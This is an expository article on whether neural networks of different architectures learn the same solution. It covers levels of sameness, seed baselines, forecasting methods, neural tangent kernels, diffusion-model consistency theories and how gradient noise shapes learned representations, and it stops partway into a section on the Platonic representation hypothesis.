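# Predicting whether different neural network architectures will learn the same solution

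## What it means for two models to reach the same solution

Neural networks with different architectures often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same task, but they may compute their answers in different ways. Researchers would like to predict whether two networks will work the same way before paying to train them. An explanation of how one model works, or the result of a safety test it passed, applies to another model only to the extent that the two have learned the same solution.

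A neural network is a function that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of those layers, including how many there are and whether they use convolution (one small filter slid across an image), recurrence (a running state that each new input updates) or attention (each position in a text draws on other positions, as in the transformers behind current language models). The weights are the adjustable numbers in the layers. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and point out that all four are fully visible. The way they interact makes prediction hard.

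"Solution" here means what a trained network computes. Training can be pictured as moving downhill on the loss landscape, a surface whose height is the loss and which has one horizontal direction for each weight. A large network's landscape has many low places. Which one a training run reaches depends partly on the seed, the number that starts the random generator and so fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. It also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

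A hidden representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer between a network's input and output layers. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that causes a particular behaviour.

### Five levels of sameness

"The same solution" can mean at least five things, and a forecast that comes true on one reading can fail on another.

| Level | Two models match if | A match does not guarantee |
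|---|---|---|
| Outputs on familiar inputs | they give the same answers on data like the training data | the same answers on other data |
| Outputs on unfamiliar inputs | they give the same answers on a kind of input absent from training | the same workings inside |
| Representations | their hidden activity at chosen layers has the same structure, up to a stated change such as a rotation | the same outputs, since later layers can read the same activity differently |
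| Algorithm | they carry out the same steps on the same intermediate quantities | the same representations, or the same location in the network |
| Circuit | corresponding components do corresponding jobs and connect in the same way | the same behaviour on inputs where other components take over |

Models can give the same outputs on familiar inputs and different outputs on new kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, while the nesting rule also requires them to pair up in order. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings like ")(", where the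 rules disagree. One cluster of models followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small third group used only the first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. Depth, the random seed and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all influenced which rule a model learned.

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient training. Both drew the same skull, but their hidden neurons computed radically different intermediate images.

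The algorithm level needs its own example. To check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, a program can sort the list and compare, or it can look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six such procedures into transformers and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96%. (Their formal criterion calls two interpretations equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other.)

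Saying that two networks share a circuit has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the circuit, because a single network can contain many circuits that explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerated the sub-networks of one tiny network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. It also found the same algorithm at several places in the network. This is a toy network, and the count may be different in a large model trained on many tasks at once.

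Similarity at one level seldom implies similarity at another. Two models that execute the same algorithm without error must agree on every input the algorithm covers, so if two models' outputs differ, something inside them differs too. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about representations: if outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. The paper adds that matching outputs do not imply matching representations, and that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

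### A worked example with two-by-two matrices

Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, even if they have only one hidden layer. In the network y = W2 W1 x, W1 turns a pair of numbers x into a hidden pair h = W1 x, and W2 turns h into the output pair y. If we replace W1 with A W1 and W2 with W2 A⁻¹, where A is any invertible 2×2 matrix, the product W2 A⁻¹ A W1 still equals W2 W1. The function is unchanged, but the hidden layer now holds A h instead of h.

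Let A have the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 3).

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first matrix | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 2) and (1, 1) |
| Rows of the second matrix | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, −4) and (0, 1) |
| Hidden activity for x = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Hidden activity for x = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Output for x = (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
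| Output for x = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two inputs produce hidden patterns at right angles in the original network but only about 8 degrees apart in the altered one. A researcher who looked only at the altered network's hidden layer would conclude that it treats the inputs as nearly alike. Both networks have the same loss on any data, so the loss alone does not favor either one during training. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the complete set of such exchanges for two-layer linear networks.

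The same matrices also illustrate how training inputs can fail to determine a function uniquely. Suppose every training example had a zero in its second position. Training would then fix only the first column of the product W2 W1. A network whose product has the rows (2, 5) and (1, −3) would match the original on all the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it would output (5, −3), while the original would output (0, 1).

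### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar features and circuits, even though they could form different ones. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces the idea to work by Li and colleagues in 2015 and by Olah and colleagues in 2020.

People want different networks to learn the same solution largely because it would save work. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, is slow even for one small model. If each network could have its own procedure for the same task, then, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues, the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed. The idea also has theoretical appeal. Simon and colleagues reason that behaviour common to many systems should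 depend mainly on what those systems share, and so should have a simpler description than any single system does.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the weak form, models converge on the same algorithms, perhaps in different internal encodings. In the strong form, the representations themselves converge. They find the weak form supported by attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. They find the strong form less well supported, because the evidence for it is mostly similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model may not transfer to another.

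The hypothesis is hard to refute as stated because the word "similar" appears in it three times without being quantified. If two networks learn different solutions, a defender can always reply that they weren't similar enough to begin with.

### The seed baseline

A similarity score for two models needs a baseline, and the natural one is the score for two runs of one architecture that differ only in the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. Its authors had been comparing training recipes as though a repeat run would return the same score. When they varied the seed, the spread between runs was roughly twice the usually quoted error bar.

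Differences between models trained with different random seeds are rarely negligible. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) reports that when one architecture is fine-tuned with different seeds on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, its predictions change on about 8% of items. So if two architectures disagree on 8% of those items, the disagreement is not evidence that architecture made a difference.

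The size of the baseline also depends on what one measures. For a language model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the standard deviation of the final loss across seeds at about 0.008. Varying only the initial weights, or only the data order, gave nearly as much (0.0076 and 0.0072, from five runs each). But runs with similar losses can still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. These probabilities diverged sharply between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, even as every model's loss kept falling. Larger models later converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Models disagreed much more on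 rare words than on common ones, so a baseline measured on common words would be far too strict for a comparison on rare ones.

Two models can differ even more on unfamiliar inputs. *Underspecification* means that several predictors fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) analyses a simplified network in which two random draws of the features give indistinguishable error on familiar data, but a shift in the inputs chosen to affect one draw has little effect on the other.

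Two seeds are seldom enough to estimate the baseline spread between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) examined fifty pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found mostly consistent training with a few outlier runs. Someone who drew an outlier as one of two seeds would badly overestimate the ordinary spread.

Changing the architecture sometimes makes two models differ more than changing the random seed does. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) collected 82 image classifiers and, for pairs of similar accuracy, counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. The count was lowest for pairs that differed only in the seed. It was higher for pairs with different training settings, higher again for different architectures, and highest when the training objective or the dataset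 differed.

In other cases, models differ no more than they would from a change of seed alone. *FlowGenesis* (2026) tests whether a network's starting size affects the result when its wiring develops during training. On a set of small clothing images, it compares representations using CKA, which scores the similarity of their overall geometry from 0 to 1. Pairs with the same starting size but different seeds scored between 0.870 and 0.906, while pairs with different starting sizes scored between 0.883 and 0.893. The second range falls within the first, so these scores show no effect of starting size beyond that of the seed. The models' predictions showed no marked effect beyond the seed either, although the finished networks still differed in their connections.

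### A forecast that can turn out wrong

A testable forecast fixes five things before training: the level of sameness, the inputs, the tolerance (how large a difference still counts as a match), the seed baseline and the scoring rule. For outputs, a simple way to include the baseline is to subtract it. Let D(A,B) be the share of inputs on which a model of architecture A and a model of architecture B disagree, averaged over many seeds, and let D(A,A) and D(B,B) be the same average for two different seeds of one architecture. Then

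excess = D(A,B) − ½ (D(A,A) + D(B,B)).

With enough seeds, the excess is zero only if the two architectures give each label equally often on every input. Suppose pairs of A seeds disagree on 6% of inputs, pairs of B seeds on 8%, and mixed pairs on 9%. The excess is 9 minus the average of 6 and 8, or 2 percentage points, so a forecast that the architectures would learn the same solution to within 3 points was correct.

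A low excess describes two architectures, and it can mislead about individual models. Suppose half of A's runs learn to count brackets and half learn to check that they nest correctly, and the same is true of B. On strings where the two rules give different answers, a model from A and a model from B disagree half the time, and so do two models from the same architecture. The excess is therefore zero, even though a given A model and a given B model have an even chance of following different rules. A forecaster has to specify whether a prediction is about architectures or individual models.

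A complete forecast in the bracket setting might cover twenty two-layer and twenty three-layer transformers trained on the same strings. It might give a probability of 0.7 that their excess disagreement will be under 5 percentage points on 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast would score 0.09 if the prediction came true and 0.49 if it failed, while a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25 either way. Li and colleagues found that two-layer models tend more towards nesting than three-layer models do, which is some reason to bet against this forecast.

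A forecast also depends on what information the forecaster may use. A forecast without training uses only the architecture, the data and calculations on the untrained network. A pilot-run forecast first trains some small models and extrapolates from them. Pilot runs already work well for choosing training settings. Simon and colleagues, for example, describe a way of scaling networks that keeps the best learning rate for a narrow model close to the best for a much wider one. Pilot runs are a riskier way to forecast which mechanism a network will learn. Someone who had seen only the smallest models of Fehlauer and colleagues would have expected models trained from different random seeds to remain different at every size, but the larger models became more similar.

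Pilot runs give at least a rough estimate of the seed baseline. A forecaster who trains no models must either predict the baseline too or state the tolerance as a multiple of a seed difference that nobody has measured yet.

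## Forecasting the learned function from architecture and data

For a few kinds of network, researchers can use the architecture and training data to calculate much of what the trained network will compute. Networks with extremely wide hidden layers are the best understood. More recently, researchers have developed competing theories that predict the individual pictures an image generator will produce.

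### Very wide networks

Let f(x) be a network's output for an input x. Let g(x) be its gradient, a list with one number per weight that says how fast f(x) changes as that weight changes. A training step on one example shifts the weights along that example's gradient. The output for any other input then changes in proportion to the overlap between the two gradients. This overlap is the neural tangent kernel:

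K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

If the kernel K(x, x′) is large, training on x also changes the network's output for x′. The gradients depend on the weights, so in an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the data. With suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Its value then depends on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights but not on the seed, and a forecaster can calculate it without training a network.

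Write X for the training inputs, y for their targets and f₀ for the network's function before training. If the kernel stays fixed and training drives the squared error to zero, the trained function is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here K(X, X) is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and K(x, X) is the row of values between the new input and each training example. Only f₀ depends on the seed. It averages to zero over seeds, so the average output of the trained networks is K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y, the standard formula for kernel regression. The formula with f₀ also gives the spread around that average, which is the seed baseline.

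The eigenvalues of K(X, X) determine the order in which the network learns. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, with initial value r₀. Each training step of size α multiplies r by (I − αK), so after t steps the errors are (I − αK)ᵗ r₀. An eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is a pattern of errors that keeps its shape and shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ at each step, so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear quickly, while those with small ones may remain when training stops. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) works through these dynamics for linear models, where the kernel is the matrix of correlations between inputs.

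Suppose a network starts by outputting 0 for everything and trains on two examples with targets 1 and 0, and its kernel table has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The eigenvalue is 1.8 for the pattern with equal errors and 0.2 for the pattern with opposite errors. With α = 0.5, each step reduces the first pattern to 10% of its size and the second to 90%. After ten steps, the network has learned the average of the two targets almost exactly but only 65% of the difference between them, so it outputs 0.83 and 0.17.

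Two architectures with the same kernel therefore have the same average function at every stage of training, so they should agree up to seed variation. (If one kernel is a constant multiple of the other, they reach the same end point at different speeds.) But the kernels have to match on new inputs too, not just on the training set. Suppose architectures A and B share the table above, and a new input has kernel values of 0.6 and 0.3 with the two training examples under A, and 0.5 and 0.4 under B. Both fit the training data perfectly, but on the new input A outputs 1.0 and B outputs 0.5. The kernel values differ by only 0.1, but the outputs differ by 0.5 because the kernel difference lies along the pattern with eigenvalue 0.2, and the regression formula divides by that eigenvalue.

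The calculation fails for networks that learn features, meaning that their hidden layers adapt to the task, because the kernel changes during training and the starting kernel no longer determines the result. Most networks in practical use learn features, and the transformers that Li and colleagues trained on brackets probably do too. A fixed kernel gives each architecture one average function, with the results from different seeds scattered around it, but those transformers formed separate clusters that followed different rules. Predicting what they learn would require a theory of how hidden layers change and of which solution training tends to reach when several fit the data.

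### Seven diffusion models that draw nearly the same pictures

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real images and have the network estimate the originals. If the sampler (the procedure that applies the steps) adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the final image. The trained model is then a function from noise to images, so two models can be compared by giving them the same starting noise and comparing the images they produce.

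Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Six used the U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, and one was a transformer. The models also differed in training method and sampler. For each pair of models, the researchers fed both the same 10,000 noise patterns and counted how often a copy-detection network gave the two resulting images a similarity score above 0.6. The least similar pair met this threshold for 70% of the patterns. When the criterion was instead a mean pixel difference below 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, the lowest rate for any pair was 68%. Two other kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed no comparable agreement.

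Agreement between models depends on the amount of training data. With few images relative to the network's capacity, every model memorises the training set, and the models agree because they all copy the same pictures. Agreement falls as the training set grows, then returns once the models have enough data to produce new images. A larger network needs more images to stop memorising, so the threshold varies with network size. The seven-model comparison used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Training history matters more when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues trained models on subsets of 64 to 32,768 images, some from scratch and others by adjusting only the attention layers of models already trained on other photographs. The adjusted models agreed less with the others in the memorising range, but the difference was minor with more data.

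Different architectures can produce similar images even when they are trained on different ones. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, split face photographs into two sets of 30,000 with no image in common. They trained a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each set. Given the same starting noise, all four models produced similar faces. These faces resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training images, so copying from the training data can't explain the match.

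Much of the match follows from two simple statistics, the average image μ and the covariance Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If the denoiser were linear, it would turn starting noise z of variance σ² into the picture

μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ²I)^−½ (z − μ).

This formula uses no information about the network. The pictures it produced for the two halves of the data were nearly identical and looked like blurred versions of the networks' own. When Wang and colleagues deliberately split the data so that the halves differed in mean or variance, the models trained on them agreed markedly less. This is good evidence that shared statistics are necessary for agreement. Pictures closer to the linear prediction were more consistent between halves, but the correlation was only 0.24, so shared statistics are not the whole cause.

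Agreement between U-Nets and transformers dropped notably when Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of models to fill in missing parts of images, which requires an extra correction at each step. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers. The researchers suspect that the correction is partly responsible for the drop, and also that it pushes the networks onto inputs unlike those in training. If the second suspicion is right, a forecast that the two architectures will produce the same outputs would hold only for inputs like those in training.

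### A theory that predicts individual images

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) use the training images and two assumptions about the architecture to calculate the images a model will generate. This is more informative than predicting only that two models will agree.

Their starting point is a puzzle. Training has a known best solution, and that solution is useless. Let z be a noisy image, xᵢ the training images, s the factor by which the noising process has dimmed them, and σ² the variance of the noise. The best possible estimate of the clean image is an average of all the training images in which xᵢ has a weight proportional to

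exp(−‖z − s xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Training images close to z get more weight. As the noise shrinks, the nearest one gets nearly all the weight and pulls z closer, so the process ends exactly on a training image. A perfectly trained diffusion model could therefore only reproduce its training set. Real models produce new images, so something stops them from reaching the optimum.

Kamb and Ganguli propose two constraints that convolution imposes. Locality means that the update to a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. They then solve for the best denoiser that obeys both. The solution has the same form as before, except that each pixel now has its own set of weights over small patches:

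exp(−‖z_patch − s p‖² / 2σ²).

Here z_patch is the patch around the pixel, and p runs over every patch of that size from every position in every training image. The estimate for the pixel is the weighted average of those patches' central pixels. Different parts of a generated image can now converge to patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic. A model with equivariance alone could produce only shifted copies of training images, while one with locality alone would have to take each patch from the same position in some training image.

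For example, if the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, the unconstrained solution can produce only those two images. With patches of three by three pixels, the constrained solution can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

Real convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros, which provides information about position near the edge. The theory accounts for this by matching edge patches only with edge patches. The table gives the median r² between predicted and actual pictures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing a constant. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers.

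| Architecture | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net without attention | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 (same-position patches) |
| U-Net with attention | – | – | 0.77 | – |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher best medians for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, at 0.94 and 0.95. The theory also reproduces particular mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a garment develop without information about how many legs there already are.

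The ResNet and the U-Net differ on faces. Each update in the ResNet can draw on a window of at most 17 by 17 pixels, while the images are 32 by 32, so the network has no information about the position of a pixel near the centre. The U-Net's window covers the whole image. On faces, where eyes and mouths always appear in about the same place, the version of the theory with same-position patches fits the U-Net better. On the other datasets it doesn't, although the U-Net could use position there as well. Whether a network uses the position information that its architecture makes available therefore seems to depend on the data.

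Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size, which shrinks as the noise is removed, in the trained networks. Their method fits only this one quantity at each noise level, but it is not strictly a forecast because it requires training a network first.

### Whether locality comes from the architecture or the data

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) disputes the first assumption. Transformers also generate new images, and attention lets every part of an image influence every other part. If locality came from the architecture, transformers shouldn't be local.

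They derive locality from the best linear denoiser instead, the Wiener filter. It breaks the image into the principal components of the training data (the independent patterns in which the images vary) and multiplies each component by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is the component's variance in the data and σ² is the noise variance. This shrinks the components with the least variance most. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. At noise variance 1, the filter estimates a pixel by giving weight 0.40 to the pixel itself and 0.24 to its neighbour. At noise variance 0.01, the weights are 0.97 and 0.02. So the region that influences a pixel shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli measured, even though this calculation involves no network.

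To test the idea, Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel in trained models. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar influence maps, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred faces, an output pixel near one eye depended on distant parts of the face, so the U-Net's maps were not compact patches. In the most convincing test, they added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, its influence map took the shape of a W. The architecture was the same, so the change in the data must have caused the change in the map.

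They also built a predictor of their own, which keeps Kamb and Ganguli's weighted average but takes the shape of each patch from the Wiener filter and drops equivariance. It needs no trained network. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, who have a competing method, later retested both theories. The scores on CIFAR-10 vary a great deal between studies:

| r² on CIFAR-10 | Kamb and Ganguli | Lukoianov and colleagues | Niedoba and colleagues |
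|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' predictor | – | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wiener filter | – | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| A second trained network | – | 0.85 (new seed) | 0.93 (different design) |

It isn't clear why the first theory's score falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Attention can't be the reason, because Lukoianov and colleagues removed it from their U-Net. The studies trained different networks, and the first reports a median while the second reports a mean. The ranking in the retest also depends on the measure, since the plain Wiener filter has the highest r² of the three but Lukoianov and colleagues' predictor has the lowest squared error. These scores alone don't justify much confidence in choosing one theory over another.

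In the last row, a second trained network predicts the first one's pictures much better than any of the theories do, even when its design is different. So the forecast that two diffusion models will agree is better supported than any current account of what they will agree on. Niedoba and colleagues raised their own method to 0.76 by tuning it against a trained network, but most of the gap remains. The evidence also comes mainly from small pictures of single subjects, though *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026) has since extended this kind of calculation to ImageNet-1K, a far larger and more varied collection.

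If a new architecture lets any pixel influence any other, the account based on data can forecast more about what it will learn before anyone trains it. This account gives a specific function without a pilot run. It also predicts that the new model will match existing ones, a prediction that held for the diffusion transformer. Kamb and Ganguli's theory needs a patch size that can't be determined until someone trains the model, and its assumptions don't hold for attention.

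The architecture-based account has the advantage when the design is more restricted, because the data-based account makes the same forecast for every architecture. A ResNet with a 17-pixel window could not develop a W-shaped map wider than 17 pixels, whatever the training images contained. Padding also matters. When Kamb and Ganguli trained ResNets on digits with the image edges wrapped around instead of padded with zeros, the outputs looked more like texture and less like digits, as their theory predicted. Lukoianov and colleagues grant in the revised version of their paper that architecture influences image quality, but hold that its main role is to capture patterns already in the data. A sensible forecast would take the shape of the patches from the data and then remove whatever the architecture can't reach.

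### Image classifiers that share a training path

Researchers can compare classifiers by their predictions on a fixed set of images. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. The architectures included fully connected networks, several convolutional designs and a vision transformer, and they also varied size, optimiser, regularisation and seed. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots.

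They described each snapshot by the probabilities it assigned to the ten classes for all 50,000 training images, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. To measure the distance between two snapshots with probabilities p and q, they averaged −log Σ √(p(c) q(c)) over the images, where the sum runs over the classes c. The distance is zero if the predictions are identical. Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure in the distances, and fifty preserved 98%. During training, the networks moved along nearly the same low-dimensional surface, or manifold, from uniform guessing towards the correct labels.

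Within that surface, architectures followed distinguishable paths. The convolutional networks formed one group, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Architecture was the best predictor of the distance between two paths, followed by the optimisation method, while the seed made little difference. A large residual network followed much the same path as a small one but moved along it faster. This suggests that pilot runs with small networks could help forecast the predictions of larger networks of the same type, at least on the training images.

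Sharing a manifold is a much weaker kind of agreement than learning the same function, however. The fully connected networks had a median training error of 1.5% and the large residual networks 0.0%, but on new images the medians were 39.7% and 9.6%. Predictions on the test images also lay near a low-dimensional surface, with 63% of the structure in three dimensions, but the architectures were further apart there than on the training images. Models of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes, so changing the architecture clearly made more difference here than changing the seed.

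In a later paper, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain the shared surface with linear models, which trace a similar one even though they never fit the data perfectly. The explanation uses the same equation as for wide networks, (I − αK)ᵗ r₀. In real images, text and sound, the eigenvalues of the input correlations fall off steeply, so a few patterns of error account for most of the movement during training. The thinness of the surface depends on how steeply the eigenvalues fall, how small the starting weights are compared with the weights that would fit the targets, and the number of training steps. The mathematics also covers models with a fixed kernel. Different architectures could therefore plausibly share the fast patterns, which come from the data, and differ on the slow ones, but the linear analysis doesn't establish this for networks that learn features.

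The shared surface should disappear when large starting weights spread the paths out. When the starting weights are large, data whose eigenvalues fall off slowly should also spread the paths out. The 2023 experiments fit this prediction. Networks that started very far from the usual initial weights did not stay on a low-dimensional surface, and the number of dimensions rose further when the eigenvalues of the input data did not fall off steeply.

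## Forecasting whether hidden representations will match

Networks that compute the same function have the same loss, even if their hidden representations differ, so a forecast has to rely on something else about training. One theory predicts the representation from the size of the initial weights, and another from the randomness of the training steps. The two theories give opposite forecasts in at least one simple case.

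### Inputs that merge or separate

Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, divide a network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into an output. They assume that the network is flexible enough for both parts to behave like arbitrary smooth functions, so its architecture hardly constrains what it learns. The general case still seems intractable, so they follow only two training examples.

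Let Δx be the difference between the two inputs, Δh the difference between their representations, Δŷ the difference between the predicted outputs and Δy the difference between the targets. If the representations start close together, the encoder and decoder are roughly linear in the region between them. Van Rossem and Saxe apply gradient descent directly to these two linear maps and consider the case where the representations move straight towards or away from each other. The distance then changes at the rate

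d‖Δh‖²/dt = −‖Δx‖² w / τ_h, where w = Δŷ · (Δŷ − Δy).

Here 1/τ_h is the encoder's effective learning rate. If the predictions differ more than the targets do, w is positive and the representations move together. If the predictions differ too little, the representations move apart. Training ends at

‖Δh‖² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), where B = √(τ_y/τ_h) ‖Δx‖ ‖Δy‖.

The decoder's effective learning rate is 1/τ_y, and A depends on the initial weights. Small initial weights make A nearly zero, so the squared distance ends near B. Two inputs with the same target have B = 0 and therefore merge.

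If two inputs share a target and the network already gets one of them right, training can correct the other by changing the decoder or by moving its representation towards the first one's. Moving the representation works when the two are close, because a smooth decoder gives similar outputs for similar representations. With large initial weights, the representations start far apart, so the decoder can fit each one separately and they keep their original arrangement.

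For example, when B is 0.5, two seeds with A values of 0.04 and 0.06 end at squared distances of 0.52 and 0.53. Two seeds with A values of 4 and 6 end at 4.06 and 6.04, so the seed determines most of the result.

With small initial weights, the architecture affects the formula only through τ_y/τ_h, which multiplies every distance by the same factor. Two flexible architectures trained on the same data should therefore arrange their inputs in the same way, up to overall scale. However, the formula can't hold for every pair of inputs in a dataset. For example, if inputs at 0, 0.1 and 10 have targets 0, 1 and 1, and the learning rates are equal, the last two inputs should merge, but the formula puts the first input 0.32 from the second and 3.2 from the third.

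### Where the smooth-map theory fits

Van Rossem and Saxe's default network had 20 fully connected layers of 500 units and used leaky ReLU, a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit. They also trained convolutional, shallow and narrow networks, a network with the shortcut (skip) connections of a ResNet, and a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Other versions replaced leaky ReLU with ReLU, ELU, tanh, swish or no nonlinearity. None of the networks was a transformer or a recurrent network.

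All of these networks learned a dataset of two examples. Once the researchers had fitted the two effective learning rates, the equations matched the training curves well in every case. Equations with two free constants could fit almost any simple curve, so the researchers also tried four altered versions on the default network. The fitting error rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61. They then fitted the rates at one choice of input and target distances and used those rates to predict the final representations at other distances. This forecast requires a pilot run, since the rates come from trained networks.

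Several things besides the two rates still depended on the architecture. The researchers chose the scale of the initial weights separately for each network, ranging from 0.1 for skip connections to 1.7 for swish, so no single scale counts as "small" for all of them. In the default network, the theory was accurate only for the second half of the layers. On the exclusive-or task, a 20-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that share an answer, but a two-layer network merged only one pair.

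The theory was less accurate on the MNIST digits. Its predicted distances between 100 images had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured ones, after an adjustment for impossible triangles like the one above. Leaving out pairs of images of the same digit reduced the correlation to 0.51. Under Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the theory fitted the training curves poorly but still predicted the final arrangement well.

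### How gradient noise selects a representation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy even when the average loss can't fall further. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, give a one-dimensional example. A network computes w₂w₁x and trains on labels equal to x plus random noise. Any weights with w₂w₁ = 1 are optimal. If the inputs and the noise both have variance 1, the expected squared gradient for one example at these optima is

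4(w₁² + w₂²).

This equals 8 when both weights are 1, and 17 when they are 2 and 0.5. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve of optimal weights and then drifted along it until both weights were 1 or both were −1, where the gradient noise is lowest.

More generally, SGD with step size η behaves approximately like continuous descent on

L + (η/4) E‖g‖²,

where L is the ordinary loss and g is the gradient from a random batch. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call this sum the entropic loss and the push from its second term an entropic force. The force matters most where L is flat, because nothing opposes it there.

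The earlier two-by-two networks show the effect on a representation. With independent inputs and label noise of variance 1, the expected squared gradient is 64 for the original network and 288 for the altered one. The minimum for any network that computes the same function is about 51. At this minimum, the hidden patterns for the two inputs are about 77 degrees apart, compared with 90 in the original network and 8 in the altered one. Every run that reaches the minimum has this angle, regardless of seed.

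### The perfect Platonic representation theorem

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that increasingly capable models converge on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. Ziyin and colleagues prove an idealised version for what they call embedded deep linear networks:

f(x) = M₂ W_D ⋯ W₁ M₁ x.

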